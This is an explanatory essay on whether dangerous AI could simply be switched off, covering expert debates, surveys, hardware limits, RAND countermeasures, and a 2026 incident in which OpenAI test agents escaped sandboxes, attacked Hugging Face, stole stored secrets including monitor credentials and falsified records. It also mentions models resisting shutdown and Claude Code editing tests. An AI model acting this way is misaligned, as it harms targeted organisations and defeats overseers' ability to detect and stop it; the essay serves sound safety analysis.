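It is unclear whether LeCun still relies on the off switch. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he put more weight on safe design while still at Meta, arguing for systems that pursue an explicit objective within built-in guardrails. He thought such systems were extremely unlikely to cause major harm if properly engineered. But a system that plans how to reach an objective is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than the systems of 2019 were, so more depends on the guardrails. In 2023 LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution for designing safe AI, but "we haven’t built" it and "we don’t know if it works."

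## How researchers assessed the reply, 2021 to 2025

LeCun's critics answered him point by point on Facebook and in public debate. From 2021, researchers also examined the off-switch reply regardless of who made it. They asked what assumptions it relied on and how many AI experts believed it.

### A catalogue of objections

Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the objections to worrying about AI into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One of the 13 technical objections is "We can Always just Turn it Off", which he called very common but answered only briefly. He wrote that computer viruses are in effect malevolent AIs of very low capability, and that anyone who realises this will see why switching off may not be practical.

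The comparison with computer viruses shows that a program can be hard to switch off without outwitting anybody. A virus survives because its copies run on machines whose owners don't know about them. But a leading AI model needs specialised hardware, so a rogue one could hide on far fewer machines than a virus, which can run on almost any computer.

Yampolskiy also quoted Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios require a long series of events and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. The same reasoning makes a successful shutdown less likely, since it needs six conditions to hold. Shermer's argument is a reason to think an emergency is unlikely, but it doesn't show that a shutdown would succeed in one.

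Yampolskiy spent much of the paper trying to explain why people are sceptical. He blamed unfamiliarity with the literature and conflicts of interest, among other things, and compared some sceptics to people who deny climate change. He may be right about some of them, but a researcher with a financial interest in AI can still have a good argument. In a follow-up with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classified sceptical views by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that the views are mistaken.

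### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

In 2023, officials at the British Foreign Office asked a visiting AI researcher whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. In a written answer, the researcher set aside whether a machine would want to resist and described six properties that can make any system hard to switch off. These properties are easier to understand from existing systems.

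The first is speed. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers had full access to the servers but didn't know what was wrong, and they made matters worse by removing code that worked.

A system can also be hard to stop because nobody realizes how powerful it is or that it is doing harm. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Customers knew the software was running and could have removed it at any time, but they left it in place for months because it seemed to be working normally.

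Engineers deliberately create the third property, robustness, by making sure a system has no single point of failure. Netflix, for example, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random to check that viewers don't notice. A service that passes this test is more reliable, but anyone who wants to stop it has to find and switch off many machines.

Shutting down a system that people depend on causes harm, even when it is easy to do. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An official who switched off an equally widespread AI system would have to accept similar damage. The researcher expected this problem to arise first, and thought that emotional attachment to AI companions might contribute to it as much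 as economic need.

The fifth property is defence, which includes weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection. A system can use its defences against people who try to disable it, or keep those defences in reserve as a deterrent. In 2007, the Storm botnet flooded the internet connections of security researchers who investigated it.

Finally, a system may copy itself to other computers. In 1988 the Morris worm, written by a graduate student, spread to perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet within about a day. This was much faster than he had intended, and administrators had to disconnect their machines from the network to clean them.

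Critics can use these properties to answer the power version of the reply without assuming that a machine wants to survive. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems fast, robust and indispensable. They have less reason to build systems that hide, defend themselves or spread, so those properties are more likely to come from attackers, mistakes or a very capable AI. The examples also give defenders of the off switch some support, because people did stop Knight's software, remove the SolarWinds code and clear the Morris worm in time to recover, though too late to prevent the damage.

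### The argument that people will have chances to intervene

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noted that critics of the idea usually made their case in newspapers and on social media, and that few academics had tested their arguments carefully. They reconstructed three of these arguments, including one they called the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Their examples were Schmidt's question from 2016 about people turning off the computers and the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent "Doomsday Computer", which was not to build one. They did not claim that either man would accept every step of their version:

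1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they automate the whole economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to intervene.
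4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The second checkpoint comes from a 2023 article by the neuroscientist Blake Richards and others. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and chips, so it would try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. On this view, an AI would be foolish to turn against people before machines could run the whole economy, and people would see that level of automation coming.

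Swoboda and colleagues separated the decision to build a superintelligence from the four checkpoints that follow it. They found those four unconvincing because a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and keep backups in many places. People might also depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

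This objection is strong against Booch's "always", which covers superintelligence too. But its strength comes largely from the definition of superintelligence, because almost any safeguard will look weak against a machine that surpasses people at everything relevant. The objection applies less to a system that is dangerous but still makes clumsy mistakes, and people might well encounter such a system first. LeCun's case for gradual progress depends on that possibility, and the division into before and after superintelligence largely fails to address it.

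They considered the earlier checkpoint more promising, but said it would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it to refrain. They doubted the first condition because new abilities in AI models can be hard to predict and developers understand little of how their models work inside. Some methods of explaining a model give plausible but misleading answers. As evidence against the second condition, they noted that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in a 2023 open letter.

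The failed pause shows that a public appeal was not enough to overcome competition. But many people at the competing companies did not believe the systems of 2023 were dangerous, so the failed pause is weak evidence of what they would do after a serious accident. The doubt that people would recognize the danger, which resembles Wiener's, is a stronger objection to the claim that dangerous AI could simply be switched off.

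### What AI experts believed

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they accepted the reply. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field had taken part in.

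The survey included the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field took it from an analysis of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, in which it was among the most common objections. Of the survey respondents, 35% agreed or strongly agreed. The table compares their average answer with the averages for two related statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

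| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differed much more over the off switch than over self-preservation. Academics were almost as likely as safety researchers to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, but many of them still thought people could turn it off. The chess robot argument would not have settled the question for these respondents, because they already expected such a drive. They may have been relying on the power version of the reply, or imagining a machine that would try to resist but be too weak to succeed.

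The figures for safety researchers appear to come from only seven people, since all nine of the group's averages in the survey are multiples of one-seventh. If so, their average of 1.29 on the statement about turning AI off means that none of them agreed with it. The overall figure of 35% has a margin of sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. A larger problem is that nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. The statement also includes the word "always", so somebody who trusts the off switch in nearly every case could reasonably disagree with it.

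Field also asked how well people knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. Most respondents therefore did not know the standard argument against the motive version of the reply, but more had heard of the term than the abstract implies.

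People who knew the safety literature trusted the off switch less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggested that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) went further, reporting that the survey shows experts' disagreement depends partly on their exposure to the main safety arguments.

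The survey cannot show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Recruitment could produce the same pattern, since people who join a safety fellowship tend to be both familiar with the literature and concerned. The 15% who agreed were probably only three or four people in a group of 20 to 26. If that group included all seven safety researchers and none of them agreed, the share among the others would be a little over 20%, still well below 41%. Recruitment might therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

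An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether information changes minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell on the dangers of AI, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish that any reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached the experiment, so each reading had about 22 readers, too few to detect a small change. The experiment was also a poor test of how years of study affect opinions, because each reading took only a few minutes.

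In 2025, researchers reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, while others complied. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that tests at Anthropic showed AI systems were willing to kill to survive. Sceptics answered that a model in an artificial test may only be following conflicting instructions or playing a role.

### How much hardware a copy needs

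Whether people could overcome a machine that resists being switched off depends largely on where it runs. The best evidence for the off-switch reply is the hardware behind frontier models, the most capable at a given time. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, advanced AI will require tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, can draw 70 megawatts excluding cooling, about as much as 58,000 average American homes. A site of this size needs a large grid connection and is hard to hide, so a government that wanted to cut the power would know where to go.

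Because few companies manufacture advanced chips, governments could also intervene by tracking where the chips go and trying to stop smuggling, much as they monitor nuclear weapons materials. HotHardware also describes a proposal for chips that regulators could shut down remotely. That would be a kill switch in the strict sense, but someone would have to build it into the chips before an emergency.

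But running a model takes far less computation than training it. A common rule of thumb is

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

running ≈ 2 × N operations per token,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and a token is a word or part of a word. Training therefore takes as much computation as producing 3 × D tokens. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 45 trillion. A single copy that wrote 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years to produce so many.

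Memory is the more important limit on where a copy can run. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would need 1,000 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary home computer but fits on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Two servers with eight of these chips each would hold the model and leave some room for working memory. The 100,000 chips at a large training site could run 6,250 such copies, and one copy could run on two rented servers in a data centre, where nobody would notice its power consumption.

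These figures suggest that shutting down a rogue model of this size would be difficult but not hopeless. It could not spread to every laptop as a virus can, so investigators could concentrate on places with suitable chips. But they would have to search thousands of rented servers as well as a few enormous buildings. Smaller or more heavily compressed models need less hardware, so the number of possible hiding places grows as engineers make models more efficient.

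In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Axios objects that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." That is true, but it matters less while one company owns all the computers.

Once an open-weight model is released, many people can run it on their own computers, and nobody can recall it. A defender of the reply can point out that the best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, its developer can switch that model off, and other companies have some time to decide against publishing a similar one. But the delay helps only if somebody detects the danger before an open-weight model catches up. It also doesn't stop thieves, who could copy a closed model's parameters as soon as its training ends.

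### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) studied what the United States could do if copies of a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. The paper considers three measures that the country might carry out quickly and alone. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, though Vermeer thought these were probably critical to a wider strategy. The study therefore covers the case in which the off-switch reply is weakest, when people can no longer contain the system.

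The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small devices. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may offer good protection. Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land would therefore take

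15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Even if the pulses worked, they could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the pulses might not be a viable option. Cutting the power to a group of data centres or to a region would be better if people knew which machines to target.

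The second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop the AI from copying itself further and keep its copies from coordinating. One way is to attack the routing system, which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But the American government would have to control most of these companies at the same time, and many of them are probably based abroad.

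Vermeer considered it easier to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. But many computers keep local copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI might not need the names, since it could store the numerical addresses.

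Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some.

Any of these methods would at best contain the AI, because copies already running would continue to run. People would then have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also harm people, since finance, public safety and much essential infrastructure rely on the internet.

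The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer" programs would try to delete it. This resembles the guard machine that LeCun proposed in 2019. Vermeer was much less confident than LeCun that it would work, calling these tools speculative and warning that people might lose control of them too. A program that spreads by itself and is hard to remove would share several of the properties that make the rogue AI hard to switch off.

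Vermeer concluded that no existing tool was likely to be reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide, and that preventing such a situation was therefore most important. He also urged governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis. Some of that work would be physical, because engineers would probably have to restructure much of the network before the internet's exchange points could be disconnected quickly.

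## How Schmidt and Tyson changed their positions, 2018 to 2026

Eric Schmidt and Neil deGrasse Tyson both said that people could switch off dangerous AI, and both later changed their positions. Tyson is an astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and presented the television series *Cosmos*. The two men knew each other from the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. Tyson served on the board while Schmidt chaired it.

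### Tyson's plug and shotgun

In *The world's most famous scientist on why we shouldn't fear the robots* (March 2017), Rowe asked Tyson which worries about AI were reasonable. Tyson said he was "completely fearless". He could see how AI could become people's overlords, but he didn't think it would happen. He said engineers build machines for particular tasks, and computers had already beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without civilisation collapsing. Elon Musk worried that AI would turn people into pets, Tyson said with a laugh, "but I can unplug AI!" He added that there were things he could do to get AI out of his house, and that in practice he wasn't worried.

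Like Booch in his talk, Tyson ended with a joke about pulling the plug, but he gave it as one of his reasons for staying calm. He also seems to have pictured a machine in his own home, which he could unplug himself, but he has no access to a system in somebody else's data centre.

Tyson also said he could shoot a troublesome AI. In a conversation transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI* (2018), the podcast host Sam Harris recalled Tyson saying on Harris's show that if an AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it with a shotgun. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a worthless goal with great skill.) Harris was paraphrasing, but Tyson confirmed the substance on 13 February 2018. According to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), he said he had publicly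 called himself fearless because he could just unplug an unruly AI "or, since this is America, I can just shoot it".

### What changed Tyson's mind

Tyson told this self-deprecating story as the closing remark of a panel he was hosting. He said that two days earlier he had an "epiphany" while listening to Harris's podcast, on which Harris put Tyson's comment to a guest who worked on AI. Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, because the transcript that MIRI published two weeks later contains this exchange.

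Yudkowsky objected that Tyson had not put himself in the machine's place. A clever prisoner with an armed guard works out what the guard wants to hear, because if he demands money and an internet connection, the guard will laugh and shoot him. Yudkowsky added that a machine could behave this way without any liking for deceit, just as a con man who only wants money still deceives people. Tyson's plan relied on a visible sign of trouble, such as too many paperclips, which a machine that understood people would have a reason to hide.

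Tyson drew a slightly different lesson. He said a machine that understood what he felt and wanted could convince him that he needed to let it out. He compared this to catching chimpanzees that refuse to enter a room because they expect something bad to happen there. A chimpanzee's caution is sensible, but it doesn't anticipate being lured, so when people throw in a banana, it goes in and they catch it.

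Tyson no longer assumed that nobody could persuade the person at the switch to leave it alone. He now doubted that the fourth condition for a successful shutdown would be met, that somebody has the authority and the will to order it, but he did not claim that pulling the plug would stop working.

Tyson's evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He quoted the podcast guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as saying that the AI "gets out of the box every time", but Yudkowsky had lost two of the five games in which he played a boxed AI. Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligence might use methods of persuasion that people could not recognise, much as somebody in the Middle Ages could look at the design of an air conditioner without seeing why it would cool a room. That possibility is a good reason not to call any guard incorruptible. But it doesn't show that an irresistible argument exists, and it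 is hard to think of an experiment that could rule one out.

Still, Tyson's worry may apply even more to switching an AI off than to keeping it in a box. It is easier for an AI to persuade people to delay a shutdown than to persuade somebody to break a rule and let it out, because people who are unsure tend to wait anyway. Harris suggested that an AI might win over a researcher by finding a cure for his sick child, and few parents would switch off a machine that was halfway to finding one.

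People can become reluctant to give up a machine even when it doesn't try to persuade them. At the 2018 debate, Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, described marines who brought in the wreck of a military robot they had named Scooby-Doo. Her company offered them another, but they wanted the original repaired because they had taken it on missions.

One remedy is to have several guards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of talking a guard into releasing it on any one occasion. Over ten separate occasions, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

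1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If three guards must all agree, and each decides independently, the chance on one occasion falls to 0.1³ = 0.1%, and over ten occasions to about 1%. But their decisions may not be independent, since an argument or a promised cure that sways one guard could well sway the others.

Another remedy is to make the system stop by default. Schmidt and Tyson's board recommended that any automated use of lethal force should have a human overseer, thorough testing beforehand, and limits in time and space. A system with a time limit stops unless somebody extends it. To keep running, it would have to persuade people to extend the limit, which is harder than persuading them to delay a shutdown. This works only if the system cannot change the limit itself.

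### Tyson in 2023 and 2026

Tyson did not become a consistent critic of AI. In 2018 he ended his story with "Yes, we're all going to die. No", which got a laugh, and in 2023 he sounded much as he had in 2017.

That spring Tyson said that AI might produce such convincing fakes that nobody would trust the internet any more, "and we just have to simply shut it down", according to Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*. He was talking about abandoning an internet that had become useless, not about stopping a dangerous machine, though the remark can look like the off-switch reply when quoted alone. Vermeer found that shutting down the internet would not be simple either. In the same interview Tyson called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a pause in AI development. He thought the signers of the open letter asking for a pause should instead have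 called for redoubled efforts to foresee and prevent harm.

At the Rev 4 conference, around June 2023, Tyson dismissed the idea of AI "overlords", a word he had also used in 2017. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that he accepted a need for some checks and balances, but seemed to doubt that the industry leaders who told people to fear AI knew what they were talking about.

None of this strictly contradicts his epiphany, because a person can believe that a superintelligence would persuade a guard to release it and also that nobody is about to build one. But Tyson had regained much of his earlier calm. He doesn't argue again in either report that AI could simply be unplugged.

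In March 2026 Tyson hosted a panel, transcribed in the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), that included Schmidt and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his closing remarks Tyson went further than he had in 2018, saying he had to agree with Soares about AI that surpasses all human intelligence. He recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated once they realised that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He had some confidence that people would likewise come to see this branch of AI as lethal and decide that no one should build it. "And everyone needs to agree to that by treaty," he added. He wanted the rest of AI to continue, including its use in medicine.

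Such a treaty avoids the problem that changed Tyson's mind in 2018, because if nobody builds a superintelligence, no guard has to resist its arguments. But the comparison with the Cold War is weaker than he suggested, because both governments knew what nuclear weapons did, whereas people still dispute whether a superintelligence would be lethal. Tyson expected agreement to come "as those dangers become more and more real", so he was still relying on people to notice the danger in time. Soares was less willing to wait. He hoped world leaders would be putting a treaty in place by 2030, and he pointed to warnings researchers were already giving.

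### Schmidt's hand on the plug

In 2016, Schmidt had offered the off switch as a reason not to worry. He later gave a talk at Harvard called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead", which is quoted, without a date, in a post by Nikola on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said people were safe as long as an AI system was not learning on its own. He expected that some years after general AI arrived, computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people could not understand, and their combined intelligence would rise very rapidly. He said "We're going to unplug them all" after describing this prospect.

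At Harvard, Schmidt proposed unplugging the machines once people could no longer follow what the machines were saying. He called this his "retort", so he was still answering a fear by proposing to pull the plug, much as he had in Stockholm in 2016. There he had imagined people doing so when they noticed that a machine wanted to destroy them. Wiener had warned that operators might lack the information to know when to act, and Schmidt's later rule makes that lack of information a reason to stop. The later rule is better because nobody has to prove that the machines mean harm.

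Schmidt also explained why he now took the danger seriously. In his example, somebody tells a computer to learn everything. It learns that it needs electricity, decides that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. Electricity is an instrumental goal here, something the computer seeks only because it helps with the task, and the story resembles the film plots Schmidt had once dismissed. "Unplug them all" might not work here, because the patients may lose power before anybody finds the right plug, and "we" would have to include every company and government that runs such a machine. Schmidt expected a serious regulatory response at that point, which might provide the authority to unplug the machines but would not by itself locate them.

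In an ABC News interview on 15 December 2024, Schmidt talked about unplugging AI as a precaution, no longer as a retort. Confino quotes him as calling it "a dangerous point" when people tell a computer to learn everything and do everything. "In theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug, metaphorically," he said. Obama's joke about the power cord was similar, but Schmidt was giving advice. Confino also reports his view that people must make sure an AI cannot counteract attempts to shut it down, which is the problem corrigibility researchers study.

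In 2016, Schmidt assumed that people could switch off a dangerous AI. By the end of 2024, he was saying that they had to prepare and protect a way to do so, which is closer to proposing a kill switch than to saying there is nothing to fear. He also wanted governments involved, and cited his late co-author Henry Kissinger's view that the future of intelligence should not be left "to people like me", as Schmidt put it.

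Schmidt's position changed less than it first appears. In 2016 he had dismissed an AI takeover only for the present, so he could become worried later without having been wrong. But he was no longer confident that people would notice and act without special arrangements.

In July 2025 Schmidt told the podcast host Peter Diamandis that the natural limit on AI was electricity rather than chips, according to The Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025). This supports the claim that people could stop a dangerous AI by cutting its power, since a system that needs so much electricity is vulnerable to losing it. But the interviewer mentioned that Meta had just signed a 20-year contract for nuclear power. A company with such a long commitment has a strong reason not to cut the supply on a mere suspicion that its AI is dangerous.

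### Schmidt's answer to Soares

At the 2026 debate Schmidt was more reassuring than he had been on ABC. He still called AI self-improvement a red line where humanity would have to decide what to allow, and expected serious regulation. But he also said there was "plenty of evidence" that a superintelligence could be contained, without citing any in that answer. He thought AI would control other AI, as LeCun had proposed in 2019. If human values did not shape the technology, he said, "we should stop and regulate it".

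Soares objected that existing systems already did things nobody had asked for. He said that Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, sometimes edited the tests its program was supposed to pass to make them easier. Schmidt answered that people should tell such a system to do all the steps, and it would follow them. Soares replied, "Sometimes," but Schmidt insisted that it would and asked Soares to trust him. If systems did follow instructions this reliably, they would shut down when told to, and nobody would need to be ready to unplug them.

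Schmidt conceded that developers cannot test for everything, because new abilities emerge as models grow. He said companies correct the resulting mistakes quickly after release. Soares replied that this is fine while AI is much less intelligent than people, but not if companies keep making it smarter. Schmidt's concession is hard to reconcile with his confidence in containment, since an untested ability might be the one that defeats it.

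It may also be hard to tell when a system has crossed his red line. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same audience that systems like Claude Code could already be competent research assistants. If researchers use such assistants to build better AI, a system may come to improve itself gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop it.

### How much two changes of mind can prove

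Tyson and Schmidt are a poor sample for inferring a trend because both began by dismissing the danger, and a man who is "completely fearless" can change only by becoming more worried. A fair count would also include people who started out alarmed and people who never changed their minds, such as Samuel, who held his view for two decades.

The same small circle also influenced both men's later views. Tyson credited his epiphany to a podcast guest who was almost certainly from MIRI, and eight years later he sided with MIRI's president. His two moves towards concern are therefore not separate confirmations of MIRI's arguments, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. Tyson is also an astrophysicist, and his change of mind doesn't strengthen the argument that persuaded him. Schmidt knows the industry far better, but his public explanations consist mostly of forecasts and imagined cases.

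None of the speakers discussed so far went from fearing that people could not stop AI to trusting the off switch. Schmidt came closest in 2026, when he said that a superintelligence could be contained. But he did not return to his 2016 position, because he wanted people to agree in advance on a point at which they might have to stop.

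## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed about noticing and stopping

In 2016 Schmidt suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and start turning off the computers. Several incidents in 2026 tested this when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. People were slow to notice what the agents were doing, but had little trouble stopping them once they understood it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

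The largest known case began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards but intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

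The harm was limited. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. But OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that the agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

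Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI system for sorting security alerts had flagged it. The company cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. It also reported the attack to law enforcement while it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

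On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it found out that its own agents were probably the attackers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

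For a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could protect only its own systems, because it had no way to switch off the agents. The company that could switch them off did not yet know they had attacked anyone.

### How long it took to notice and act

The table lists the main delays. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The Medicare dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and the length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

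| Event | Who noticed, and when | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in OpenAI training runs reach the internet, 26 May | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | OpenAI takes the affected system offline on 5 July, after a crash | 40 days from event to action |
| Agents gain administrator rights over the same system, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 27 June | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop; system offline on 5 July | 8 days from alert to action |
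| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July; OpenAI links the attack to its own agents on 20 July | 2 days until access ends, 9 until OpenAI knows |
| Agents break into OpenAI's own cloud systems, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to action |
| OpenAI learns which model was mainly responsible, from 20 July | – | Staff shut down the last known version on 29 July | 9 days |
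| A model opens non-public Medicare statistics, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI tells the Australian government on 10 September | At least 44 days to notice, 84 to notify |
| An agent in a training run gains internet access, 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI stops the run and begins a wider pause | Same day, by OpenAI's count |

In July, 98% of the delay came before the alert. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July. About 276 hours later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to a shutdown, and responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after that. A faster off switch would therefore have made almost no difference, which is consistent with Wiener's argument about the time people need.

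People had also seen earlier signs without understanding them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the shared messages, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity crashed a shared system, OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another on a large scale. Agents were on the internet again within a day of the restart.

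OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI largely accepts this, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. Detecting the danger, the first condition for a successful shutdown, therefore requires both an alarm and somebody who understands what it means and tells a person who can stop the run.

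Even the short delay on 19 July gave the agents time, after the alert at 12:03, to create an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, the agents solved one of the tasks that OpenAI had set them.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule had applied on 19 July, and the alert had counted as severe, the runs would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. If staff are still unsure by the deadline, they are expected to pause the activity rather than delay the decision, which is also the advantage of the time limits that Schmidt and Tyson's board recommended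 for weapons. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would be a kill switch.

The rule helps only if there is an alert. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack.

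The monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of some of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The examples they found were small experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, people would use the same records to find out what an agent had done, and the investigators could not rule out having missed other falsifications.

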